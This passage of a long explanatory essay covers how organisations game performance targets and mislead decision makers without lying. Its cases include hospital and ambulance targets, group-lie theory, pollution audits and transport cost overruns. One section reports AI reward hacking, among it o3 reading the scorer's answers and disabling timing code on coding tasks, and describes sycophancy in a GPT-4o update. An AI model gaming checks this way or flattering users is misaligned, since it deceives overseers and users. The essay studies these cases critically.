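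New Zealand introduced a six-hour target for emergency department stays in 2009. To separate real gains from apparent ones, *New Zealand's emergency department target* compares the reported length of stay at four hospitals with a total that includes time in short-stay units, where patients could wait without counting towards the target. Reported stays kept falling until 2012, but total stays fell only until 2010, and greater use of the units explains most of the difference. As in England, the early improvement seems to have been at least partly real.

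Nobody knows how much of the English improvement was real, because most of the figures came from the trusts and the government never systematically audited them. Bevan and Hood suspect that ministers may have preferred not to look, since they too benefited from good numbers. If so, the trusts were more closely aligned with ministers than with patients. Gaming also had limits. England lowered the four-hour target from 98% to 95% in 2010, and hospitals still missed it nationally from July 2015, according to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*. If hospitals could have reported any figure they liked, they would presumably have kept meeting the target.

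Even meeting the ambulance target honestly would have achieved less than the government hoped. The government expected the target to save up to 1,800 lives a year, because a quick response matters greatly when someone's heart has stopped. But such cases make up less than 5% of ambulance work, according to *Prioritizing novel and existing ambulance performance measures through expert and lay consensus*, and response times were a much poorer proxy for survival in the rest.

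### Rules that become ends

English managers chased the targets because their jobs depended on meeting them. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials may come to value a rule for its own sake. A bureaucracy needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly and builds their careers around doing so. In time they stop seeing the rules as a means to an end. This causes little trouble in the ordinary cases the rules were designed for, but it leads to absurd results in unusual ones. Merton called the process the displacement of goals.

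His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for US citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials turned him down because he had left the country, although he had left on an American ship to serve an American expedition. The rule presumably existed to test an applicant's attachment to the United States, and the service that disqualified Balchen was good evidence of that attachment.

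Merton illustrated his argument but did not test it, and it is hard to tell from outside whether an official follows a rule because he values it or because he fears the consequences of breaking it. Peter Blau, who observed two American agencies for *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), thought that fear explained more. He found that officials who felt secure in their jobs adapted to change more readily than anxious ones, who clung to procedure. If Blau was right, much goal displacement is another case of rewarding a proxy. Superiors can check whether an official followed the rule more easily than whether the decision was sensible, so following the rule is safer. To distinguish the two motives, one would have to remove the penalty and see whether the official became more flexible.

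The English inspectors encountered a common view in ambulance trusts that reaching a patient in 8.01 minutes and saving their life counted as a failure. This sounds like a complaint, since people who had come to value the eight-minute target for its own sake would not have found it odd.

### What officials want

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, proposed in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials want larger budgets because these bring salary, power and prestige. He argued that officials get them because the legislature doesn't know what services cost and can't buy them elsewhere. Suppose *Q* weather stations are worth 20*Q* − *Q*² million dollars to a legislature, and each costs 12 million. Four stations give the largest surplus, 16 million, since they are worth 64 million and cost 48 million. But if the weather bureau offers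 eight stations for 96 million or none at all, the legislature has no reason to refuse, because eight stations are worth exactly 96 million. The bureau ends up twice as large as it should be, with no net benefit to the public.

The model depends heavily on that take-it-or-leave-it offer. Gary Miller and Terry Moe pointed out in 1983 that a legislature can keep quiet about what it would pay and ask for a list of prices. It would then order four stations. The supposed motive is also doubtful. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that American federal employees in fast-growing agencies earned little more than those elsewhere. Niskanen later accepted that officials care more about the part of the budget they can spend as they like than about its total size.

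Other writers have argued that officials have different aims. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials prefer interesting policy work in a small, prestigious office, and are happy to give up large budgets and the routine work that comes with them. This fits Britain's reforms after 1988, which moved most civil servants into separate agencies with the cooperation of senior officials. James Q. Wilson thought that agencies often value autonomy above growth. He described how J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug investigations, which would have brought more money but also more risk of corruption and failure.

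Reputation matters as well. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in Wisconsin where researchers published a ranking of one group of hospitals, sent private reports to a second group and gave a third no report. The hospitals in the published ranking made much greater efforts to improve. Their managers did not expect to lose patients, and the hospitals lost none, but managers of hospitals with poor scores were concerned about their hospitals' reputations.

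Bevan and Hood also stress that people in the same organisation differ. They distinguish "saints", who report their own failures; "honest triers", who neither report nor hide theirs; "reactive gamers", who share the principal's goals but game the targets when they can; and "rational maniacs", who reject those goals and manipulate data to conceal this. St George's, a London hospital trust, acted like a saint in 2000 when it reported two runs of bad results in its heart and lung transplants and chose to suspend the programme.

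So we can predict little about where an organisation will drift just from knowing that its officials have interests of their own. A department run by budget maximisers will expand, while one run by Dunleavy's officials will try to shed staff. The direction depends on what the particular officials want and how much freedom they have to pursue it.

### Competition

Bevan and Hood suggest that gaming drives out honest reporting, because people see that they can be penalised for it. An organisation can also become more dishonest without anyone in it changing their mind, since a manager who loses her job for reporting true waiting times may be replaced by one who misreports them.

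Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, treats an organisation's routines as something like genes, which spread or disappear according to how well their carriers do. He uses the Price equation, borrowed from evolutionary biology, to separate competition between groups from competition within them:

*w̄* Δ*π̄* = Cov(*w*, *π*) between groups + average Cov(*w*, *π*) within groups

Here *π* is the trait of interest, *w* is how much a group or person multiplies, and a bar marks an average. Imagine a company with two shops of ten salespeople each. Eight salespeople in the first shop give honest advice, and two in the second do. A year later the first shop has won customers and employs 20 people, of whom 15 are honest. The second has shrunk to six, of whom one is honest. Pushy salespeople now make up a larger share of each shop, but the honest share of the whole company has risen from 50%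 to 62%. In the equation, competition between the shops contributes +0.21 and competition within them −0.06. Their sum, 0.15, divided by average growth of 1.3, gives the rise of about 12 percentage points.

The equation only tallies changes and does not explain why honest shops attract customers. If customers could not recognise honest advice, the pushy shop might have grown instead. But the equation helps explain why competition can correct an organisation's drift or cause it.

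Public services usually lack the correction that comes from letting failing organisations close. Bevan and Hamblin recall that a British attempt in the 1990s to make hospitals compete failed partly because ministers could not let a bad hospital close when local people depended on it. Star ratings were meant to put similar pressure on managers while keeping the hospitals open, but this pressure did not remove bad practices. The inspectorate had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders for altering response times. Up to three years and at least two changes of leadership later, its control room was still altering them, and did so for nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

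### The nearest counterparts in AI

A proxy that a principal rewards corresponds closely to a *misspecified reward*, a training signal that differs from what the developer wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game. Its reward was the game's points, and it learned to circle endlessly through targets that earned points without finishing the race. They trace gaps in rewards to the same causes as gaps in contracts, such as the cost of drafting and the difficulty of describing everything one cares about. LaCroix and Bengio add that approximating a principle such as "do no harm" takes more rules as a firm or machine has more ways to act, and the number of rules may grow exponentially.

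The boat program had no concept of racing, whereas everyone in an ambulance control room knows what ambulances are for. This difference between institutions and AI has become less clear. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, described how OpenAI's model o3 cheated on programming tasks. When asked to speed up a piece of code, for example, it found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already worked out, and disabled the timing code. It cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of tasks, where it could see how the scoring worked, but in fewer than 1% of attempts at another. METR asked it ten times whether the user had intended such behaviour, and it answered no every time.

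Understanding a purpose is therefore not enough to make a person or a model pursue it, but in institutions it does lead some people to resist. Staff exposed false ambulance times, and four of nine English trusts that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists discovered this themselves. METR's results provide no comparable evidence that understanding what users wanted restrained o3, since the model may have compared its behaviour with their wishes only when asked.

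Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution also has no simple equivalent in AI. A school can pay a flat wage and rely on its teachers' willingness to do some unrewarded work. But if a developer gives every action the same reward, the system learns nothing from the training, and the developer can only rely on whatever good habits the system acquired earlier.

Goal displacement is more like a system learning the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a game in which a character runs through obstacles to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the character often ran past it to the far right. The program had been rewarded for getting the coin but had learned to go right. As with Balchen's application, the mistake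 was invisible until an unusual case arose in which following the rule no longer served its purpose. Merton's officials, however, had once known the purpose and lost sight of it, while nothing suggests that the program ever had the coin as its goal.

Members' own interests are the hardest to find a parallel for in AI. People come to work wanting money, status and an easy life, whereas Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI system in principle starts with whatever goal its designer gives it. A conflict can still arise once the system has a reward that differs from what people want, because each side may do better at the other's expense. They call such a system "weakly strategic", and reserve "strongly strategic" for one that might manipulate people or rewrite its own reward. But Niskanen's and Dunleavy's theories start from what people are known to want, so they offer little help in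 guessing which goals an AI system might acquire by accident.

AI is selected twice, first when training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and again when developers choose which versions to release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and withdrew it within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up ratings to the training signal, and that users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some of its own testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable quantitative results and released it.

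## How a group can deceive when no member lies

An ambulance controller who changes a response time of 8.2 minutes to 7.9 is lying. A minister who believes the altered figures and later quotes them to Parliament misleads her listeners without lying. That falsehood can still be traced to a liar, but an organisation can also mislead people when nobody in it has lied, through what its managers leave out of their reports or which researchers it decides to fund.

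### Lies, deception and honest persuasion

*Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (Hormio, 2022) defines lying as stating something you believe to be untrue but want your audience to believe. Many philosophers reject the condition that a liar must want to be believed. *Group Assertions and Group Lies* (Marsili, 2023) gives the example of Pete, a robber whom a security camera has clearly filmed. Pete denies that he was there because a local law gives him lower bail if he does, and he plans to skip bail. He knows that nobody will believe him. He still seems to be lying, and if he is, a lie need not be an attempt to deceive.

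Misleading someone requires neither a lie nor a motive. Suppose a hospital starts to accept the sickest patients in its region and truthfully publishes its rising death rate. Readers may wrongly conclude that its care has got worse, which would be against the hospital's own interests.

Deception, where the false belief must serve the misleading system's goal, doesn't require a lie either. In another of Marsili's examples, a company called Nicotella discovers that its new e-cigarette can explode. The board hides the evidence and tells the marketing department to claim only that the smoke is safe. That claim is true, but customers conclude that the device is safe too, as the board hoped.

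In self-deception, the system that holds the false belief also benefits from it. Hormio describes groups that admit only evidence for what they would like to believe, or that commission a consultant's report on a conveniently narrow question. The people in a group who arrange this can be different from the people it fools. If the directors who chose the narrow question retire, and their successors read the report in good faith, the company has deceived itself even though none of its current directors have deceived themselves.

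Honest persuasion means changing people's minds with evidence that the persuader believes is sound and representative. Wilhelm Hueper, an American cancer researcher, did this when he showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which cigarette makers set up in 1954, supported his work. According to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), the committee did so because another cause of lung cancer helped to obscure the role of smoking. It was using Hueper's honest work to deceive people.

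### Can a group believe what its members do not?

On the best-known account of group lies, by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a group lies to somebody if it states a claim to them, believes the claim is false, and intends to be deceptive about it. An authorised spokesperson can make the statement for the group, whatever she privately thinks. As Dunn explains in a review of Lackey's book *The Epistemology of Groups*, this means a group can lie when no member does. Lackey ties a group's beliefs to its members more closely than its statements, because we can authorise others to speak for us but not to believe for us.

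*Group belief*, a short article from Oxford University Press, argues against the view that a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to treat as its position. It describes a philosophy department whose members agree to call Jane Smith the best applicant, though privately they all think only that she is the one the administration is most likely to approve. Since the department recruits and defends her as the best, some philosophers conclude that it believes she is. The article's counterexample is a lightly fictionalised Philip Morris, the tobacco company, whose directors all know that smoking is dangerous but jointly adopt the position that it isn't. If joint agreement were enough for belief, the company would be sincere when it advertised smoking as safe.

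This is a strong objection to joint agreement, but Lackey also uses it against groups that vote on premises and deduce a conclusion, as the bank's loan committee did. She argues that such a group could change its voting rule until it got the belief it wanted. Dunn seems right to reply that a charter might fix the rule in advance, so the group could not choose its beliefs at will. Lackey's argument rules out beliefs that a group can adopt for convenience, but a group might still believe something its members don't.

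Lackey proposes that a group believes something if a significant share of the members responsible for the matter believe it, and their reasons, taken together, are not seriously incoherent. On the loan committee, one of the two members against lending thought the firm was solvent but the project unsound, while the other thought the reverse. Their reasons contradict each other, so the committee probably has no belief about whether the loan is wise. If it voted on each premise and announced that the loan was wise, it would be asserting something it did not believe, but it wouldn't be lying. Dunn worries that if conflicting reasons can prevent a group from having a belief, groups will have few beliefs, because colleagues often agree on a conclusion for different reasons.

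Organisations are often unsure whether their claims are true. Marsili proposes that a group lies if it makes a claim it considers more likely to be false than true. A food company that thinks an additive is probably harmful and calls it harmless would then be lying. An oil company that calls a chemical safe without checking would be "bullshitting" rather than lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses that term for speaking without caring whether one's words are true.

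Hormio addresses the harder problem of disagreement inside the group. She imagines an oil company whose scientists confirm that fossil fuels are changing the climate. Its directors sincerely believe this is a socialist ploy and place an advertisement calling the science unreliable. Hormio counts the advertisement as a lie. In her view, an honest statement from an expert organisation must fit what its own specialists know, unless the organisation can give a coherent reason to depart from it. The organisation must also have formed its position in good faith from the best available evidence. On climate science, the company's beliefs are those of its scientists, and the directors can't overrule them merely by disagreeing.

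This is a very broad use of the word "lie", since everyone who approved the advertisement believed it. It also depends on who counts as the specialist. Hormio anticipates that a company might hire compliant experts, and her good-faith condition excludes them, but an outsider may find it hard to tell a compliant expert from a dissenting one. *On group lies and lying to oneself* (2023) raises the related worry that Lackey's theory may let groups escape the charge of lying.

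### A press office with a false brief

Researchers who study deception by AI also face disputes about what a system believes. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines belief, intention and deception only in terms of behaviour. In its example, a defender knows whether it is strong or weak, but a potential attacker doesn't. Weak defenders are rare, so the defender's best policy is always to stand its ground, and the attacker's is to attack only if the defender retreats. The paper's test of whether the defender intends to prevent an attack is what it would do if the attacker were certain not to attack. The defender would then behave honestly, standing its ground when strong and retreating when weak. A weak defender therefore bluffs because of the effect on the attacker.

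Suppose a press officer tells reporters that her company's heaters are safe. She has read the company's brief and believes it, but the brief is false. She isn't lying under any of these definitions. Whether the company is lying or deceiving depends on how it produced the brief.

| Origin of the brief | A lie, on Lackey's definition? | Honest, on Hormio's conditions? | Deception, on the functional definition? |
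|---|---|---|---|
| The directors know that the heaters catch fire and wrote the brief to hide it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A laboratory made an arithmetical slip, and everyone believes its result | No | Yes | No |
| The company's engineers reported fires, but the directors sincerely distrust them | Doubtful, since the directors do not mean to deceive | No, since the brief contradicts what the engineers know | Only if the directors would have accepted the report had it not threatened sales |
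| The company replaced every laboratory that found a fault, and the present one honestly finds none | No, since nobody believes that the heaters are unsafe | No, since the company did not seek the best evidence in good faith | Yes, if it replaced them because their findings would have cost it sales |

The definitions differ most over the replaced laboratories. Nobody in the company knows that the heaters are dangerous, yet the company would probably have kept its first laboratory if customers had been certain to buy the heaters anyway. Of the three definitions, only the functional one applies equally to a company and a piece of software, because it requires no theory of what either believes. But it requires knowing what the company would have done in other circumstances, which is often hard to establish.

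### Bad news in a hierarchy

Imagine a head office that oversees 100 projects, of which 30 are failing. News of a failure has to pass through five managers, each of whom passes it on with probability 0.9. None of them says anything untrue. One leaves an item out to keep his summary short, and another decides to wait for firmer figures. The chance that a warning reaches the top is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the head hears about 18 of the failing projects. She hears nothing about the other 12, or about the 70 healthy ones. The chance that a silent project is failing is

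0.3 × 0.41 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.41) ≈ 15%

A head who knows how this filter works correctly gives each silent project a 15% chance of failure. She has still lost information, because she would have to inspect all 82 silent projects to find the 12 that are failing. A head who takes silence as proof of success is wrong about those 12. A head who knows only roughly that managers hold warnings back does little better. If she thinks each manager passes on 98% of warnings, she will put the risk at only 4%.

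These numbers are for managers who treat all projects alike. Suppose instead that half the projects are the head's favourites, and managers pass on only 80% of warnings about those but every warning about the rest. The average is still 90%, but a favourite with no reported warning now has a 22% chance of failing, while any other project with no reported warning has none. If the head applies the 15% figure to everything, she will underestimate the risk to the projects she likes best.

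The filter misleads because it removes only reports of failure. If healthy projects also sent reports, and managers lost those just as often, the chance that a silent project was failing would be 30%, the same as for any other project.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most economic models of communication into those where people can withhold information but not lie, and those where they can lie freely. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began the work on withholding in 1981. In their models, a sceptical listener can often learn the truth, because anyone with good news will prove it and the listener can then infer bad news from silence. That inference fails in our hierarchy because managers say nothing about healthy projects either. The head could require a signed statement of whether each project is on track or failing. A manager could then hide a failure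 only by lying, and some people who would leave out an awkward fact would not sign a false statement.

### Experts with aims of their own

The managers in this example may not have wanted to influence the head. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses an expert who does want to influence a decision and can say anything without penalty.

Suppose a flood agency knows how much money the country's sea walls need, while the legislature knows only that any amount from 0 to £100 million is equally likely. The legislature wants to grant exactly what the walls need, but the agency wants £10 million more. If the legislature believed exact figures, an agency that needed £40 million would ask for £50 million. The legislature would learn to discount the agency's requests, the agency would inflate them further, and exact figures would soon be uninformative.

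But the legislature can still believe the agency if it says only whether its need is low (under £30 million) or high. The legislature then grants the middle of the reported range, which is £15 million for "low" and £65 million for "high". An agency that needs exactly £30 million would like £40 million. Both grants are £25 million away from that, so it has no preference between the two reports. An agency that needs less does better by saying "low", and one that needs more does better by saying "high", so neither has a reason to misreport.

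Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, an expert in equilibrium always in effect reports only which range the truth falls in. The ranges become more informative as the two sides' aims converge. In our example, an agency that wanted only £5 million extra could use up to three ranges, and one that wanted £1 million extra could use up to seven. If it wanted £25 million extra or more, nothing it said would be credible. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people with identical interests can tell each other everything, and people with directly opposed interests can tell each other nothing useful.

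In equilibrium, the legislature does not know the exact need, but it is not deceived. When it hears "high", it correctly concludes that the need is between £30 million and £100 million. To be deceived, it would have to be wrong about the agency's aims. If it thought the agency wanted the right amount, it would take the request for £50 million at face value and overpay by £10 million.

*Bureaucratic Expertise versus Legislative Authority* (Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen, 1985) models deception in budgeting. The model builds on Niskanen's budget-seeking bureau and on Miller and Moe's reply to it, and adds the assumption that politicians have difficulty observing what a bureau produces. Bendor and his colleagues found that, under some plausible conditions, a bureau will overstate the costs of its programmes and understate their benefits.

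A bureau has an obvious reason to overstate its costs, but it could also gain by understating its benefits, for example if the legislature wants a fixed result. Suppose the legislature wants weather stations to cover 80% of the country, and each station really covers 10%. If the bureau says that each covers only 8%, the legislature will pay for ten stations instead of eight.

A legislature can deter a bureau from overstating its costs without checking every claim. Suppose a bureau runs four stations for $12 million each but claims they cost $15 million each, and so receives an extra $12 million. If auditors catch it, they take back the $12 million and cut its budget by another $28 million. Overstating then pays only when the chance of an audit is below 30%. *Bureaucratic Provision* suggests another restraint. In its model, a bureau can also spend resources arguing its case to the legislature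 and the public, and there can be an equilibrium in which this ability deters it from lying about costs.

An organisation can overstate its costs without anyone lying. If an estimate passes through five offices and each adds 10% to be safe, the final figure is 61% too high. This could be an honest mistake, but that would seem less likely if the same offices added nothing when the money came out of their own budgets.

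### Honest researchers and selected results

A company can also mislead people through researchers it doesn't control, without asking any of them to change their findings. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

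Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published many papers and rose to influential positions without changing his views on method. A large trial later showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. They are estimated to have killed tens of thousands of people or more.

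Holman and Bruner's model contains 20 researchers who choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time. Their methods differ, so the drug looks better to some than to others. They share results and update their beliefs rationally. Occasionally one leaves, and a newcomer adopts an existing researcher's method, most likely that of a highly productive one. A company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look better.

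Suppose each of 20 researchers runs 75 trials a round, and five of them use flattering methods. Those five will train 25% of newcomers, or 44% if the company pays each of them for 100 more trials. In the simulations, more industry money made the community less likely to settle on the better choice, although funding never changed any individual's method. The extra money had no such effect when everyone used the same method.

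Public money could make matters worse. When a public funder rewarded the most productive researchers, it gave more money to those the company had already made productive. Public funding improved the outcome only when the funder ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity.

Weatherall and colleagues studied a cheaper strategy, in which a propagandist funds nothing and only passes on genuine studies that suit him. In their model, scientists test a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one, which succeeds 50% of the time. Policy makers start out sceptical and hear from some of the scientists and from the propagandist, who forwards every result that makes the new treatment look worse than the old one.

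Suppose the new treatment succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time, and a minister gives the higher figure a 25% chance. Twenty studies each treat ten patients. Fifteen report six successes and five report four. If the minister sees all 20 studies, Bayes' rule raises her confidence in the higher figure to 95%. If she sees only the five poor results and takes them at face value, it falls to 4%. But like the head of the hierarchy, she can correct for the filter if she understands it. If she knows that there were 20 studies and that the propagandist forwards every result below five successes, she can infer that the other 15 were better, and her confidence returns to about 95%.

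In many of the simulations, scientists reached the truth while policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. The propagandist did best when the treatments were hard to tell apart, studies were small and policy makers listened to few scientists. If the new treatment's true success rate is 55%, about 26% of ten-patient studies make it look worse than the old one, but fewer than one in a thousand studies of 1,000 patients do. Adding scientists can help the propagandist if policy makers don't listen to more of them, because the extra studies give him more misleading results to forward.

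A propagandist who runs his own studies also benefits from keeping them small. If he has 1,000 patients and the new treatment works 55% of the time, he could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the 450 or so failures. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour the treatment, leaving him no unfavourable result to publish.

These models show that selection can mislead rational people, but they don't measure how often it does. Some of the propagandist's influence came from policy makers counting the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Without double counting, the pattern was similar but weaker.

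### Deception or error?

An organisation deceives when its misleading behaviour depends on the false belief that behaviour produces. A convenient falsehood is not enough to show this. Managers forget things and researchers like quick methods, and some of the resulting errors will favour their organisation by chance.

In Weatherall and colleagues' model of "fair" journalism, a journalist reports one study from each side in every round, as American broadcasting rules once encouraged. Policy makers still move towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if he had picked two studies at random. He misleads them but doesn't deceive them, because he would choose the same studies whatever they believed.

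The tobacco companies easily pass this test. Their own research had already linked smoking to disease, and they promoted doubt to delay regulation. They also met Lackey's definition whenever they stated outright that smoking was safe.

The case of the heart drugs is less clear. Companies may have preferred Morganroth's method because it made their drugs look good, or because it was quick and cheap. Winkle's lost contracts fit either explanation, since he had become both more critical and more expensive. It would help to know whether the companies turned down methods that were cheap but unflattering. We can't learn this from Holman and Bruner's model, because it assumes that the company chooses researchers by how good their methods make the drug look.

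Whether the hierarchy deceives its head depends on why the managers omit warnings. If they do it to save space, they mislead her by mistake. If they do it because she cuts the budgets of failing projects, they should report more warnings once she stops, and that change would be evidence that the omissions had served to protect budgets.

Selection between firms is the hardest case for the functional definition. Suppose 100 makers of food supplements all sincerely believe in their products, and only those with the most appealing false claims stay in business. The claims survive because customers believe them. Yet no firm is deceiving anyone, since each would say the same thing if its sales were guaranteed. Nor is the market, since it has no goal for the false beliefs to serve. The system still reliably misleads customers, and correcting one firm's claims would do little to change it.

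Calling something deception in the functional sense does not settle who is to blame. Lackey and Hormio want to hold groups responsible for what they say, and for that purpose it matters what the directors knew. The functional test is more useful to a regulator who wants to predict what a company will do next. If a false safety brief came from an arithmetic error, correcting the error should be enough. But if the company dropped every laboratory that found a fault, the regulator should expect it to drop the next one that does.

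## How far institutions and expert communities mislead decision makers

The models of filtered reports and selective funding show how a group can mislead people without lying, but not how often groups do so. To measure that, researchers need a record of the truth that the group did not produce. They have found at least four kinds: repeat measurements at polluting factories, the final bills for railways and roads, satellite images of the earth at night, and a regulator's files on drug trials.

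### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtiest factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules against cheating look strict, since the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

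In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half the plants to move to new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Towards the end of the two-year experiment, they sent engineers from independent technical colleges on unannounced visits to repeat the auditors' measurements at a sample of plants from both groups.

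Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a dangerous air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. A clean report was therefore very weak evidence that a plant met the limit. Auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit, so at least 52% must have been over it despite a clean report. This means at least 56% of the plants with clean reports (52/93) were over the limit, compared with 59% of all plants.

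Auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the engineers should have found the same pattern as the auditors. The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had, perhaps because it was cheaper to make up a passing figure than to document a low one. Plants said they paid 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

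Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated a fifth of the readings, and in the second year the most accurate auditors earned more. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the change. The changes were introduced together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The accuracy pay probably helped, because reported pollution rose sharply just when it began, but the researchers did not randomise it.

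Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly through cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for some of this difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, where an accurate report was most likely to lead to a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

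It is unclear whether anybody was deceived, because the regulator already thought the audits useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. It lost information but did not come to believe anything false, like a head office that knows its managers hold back warnings. The dirtiest plants benefited, and people who lived with the pollution were harmed. The auditors who invented readings knew what they were doing, but nobody had to organise them. Plants could choose a lenient auditor, and an honest one who charged the full cost of the work would have struggled to find clients.

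Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015. In a later experiment in Surat, published by Michael Greenstone and colleagues in 2025, every plant had a continuous emissions monitor, but only half had to buy permits for the particles they emitted. Those plants emitted 20–30% less than the others. Accurate readings seem to reduce pollution more when plants have to pay for what they emit.

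### What railways and roads cost

Governments rely partly on cost forecasts when they decide whether to build transport projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the forecasts that decision makers had at approval with the final costs of 258 such projects, worth US$90 billion. After adjusting for inflation, the overrun averaged 28% across all projects, 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Almost nine projects in ten cost more than forecast, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

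The statistics confirmed what others had suspected. According to Pacific Standard's *Derailing the Boondoggle*, Don Pickrell had earlier examined rail projects in eight American cities and concluded that technical improvements could not fix the estimates, because the problem was how the federal government awarded grants. The US transport department soon stopped funding such research.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, and his co-authors concluded that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation", by which they meant lying. They reasoned that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth and that forecasters should learn from them, but these mistakes fell nearly all on one side and continued for decades.

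There is also direct evidence of intent. In the 1980s the planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed American planners and consultants, many of whom described revising forecasts repeatedly because their superiors disliked the results. In 2013 Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote of civic projects that "the first budget is really just a down payment" and that nobody would approve anything if they knew the real cost.

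But honest forecasters can produce one-sided errors too. In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013), the transport economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out that we see final costs only for the projects that governments build, and that governments choose projects partly because the forecasts look good. Suppose that many possible tunnels would each cost £100 million and be worth £110 million. An honest engineer estimates their costs at £80 million, £100 million or £120 million, each equally often, so her average is right. The government builds every tunnel that appears to cost less than it is worth, so it builds those estimated at £80 million and £100 million. Half of these tunnels come in on budget and half cost 25% more than forecast. None comes in under budget, because the government rejected every tunnel whose cost the engineer had overestimated.

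This weakens both steps of the argument for lying. Selection turns errors in both directions into errors in one direction, and the pattern can last as long as estimates remain imprecise. But this doesn't rule out lying, and both can happen together. If promoters know that the government picks the projects that look cheapest, they have a reason to make theirs look cheap. Flyvbjerg's *Misrepresentation Drives Projects* makes a similar point, complaining that good projects lose to those with better misrepresentation. It also accepts that even complex buildings such as the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao can be finished on time and on budget.

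Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui made a different objection in a 2018 article, where they called the case for deliberate underestimation a set of "plausible untruths". Projects often change between the first approval and the final bill. If a city approves a £300 million tramway and later adds two stations for £60 million, it spends 20% more than forecast but gets two more stations. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would measure overruns from later, once the design is settled, which makes them look much smaller. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied the same year that politicians need to know the cost at the first approval, because that is when they commit themselves. The early forecast is the right one for judging whether politicians were misled, but a gap between it and the final bill does not show that anyone misled them on purpose.

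Sincere optimism is another possibility. A comment in Access Magazine, written within a year of the study, argued that deliberate falsifiers were less common than people who "earnestly believe they are honest professionals" while they promise low costs and many passengers. It also listed who gained from the projects, including construction firms, investment bankers, developers and landowners. Flyvbjerg later moved some way towards this view. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, he blamed both psychology and power. He also reported that only 8.5% of the projects in his much larger database had met both their budgets and their deadlines.

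Legislators can protect themselves against low forecasts without settling whether past overruns came from lies, optimism or selection. They can look up how much similar projects overran and add that percentage to the new forecast. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes this method, called *reference class forecasting*, which the American Planning Association endorsed in 2005. For British railways, Flyvbjerg and the consultants COWI suggested in 2004 adding 40% for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. The adjustment works only while promoters don't respond to it. If they expect the government to add 40%, they can submit a lower forecast.

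### Growth figures and night lights

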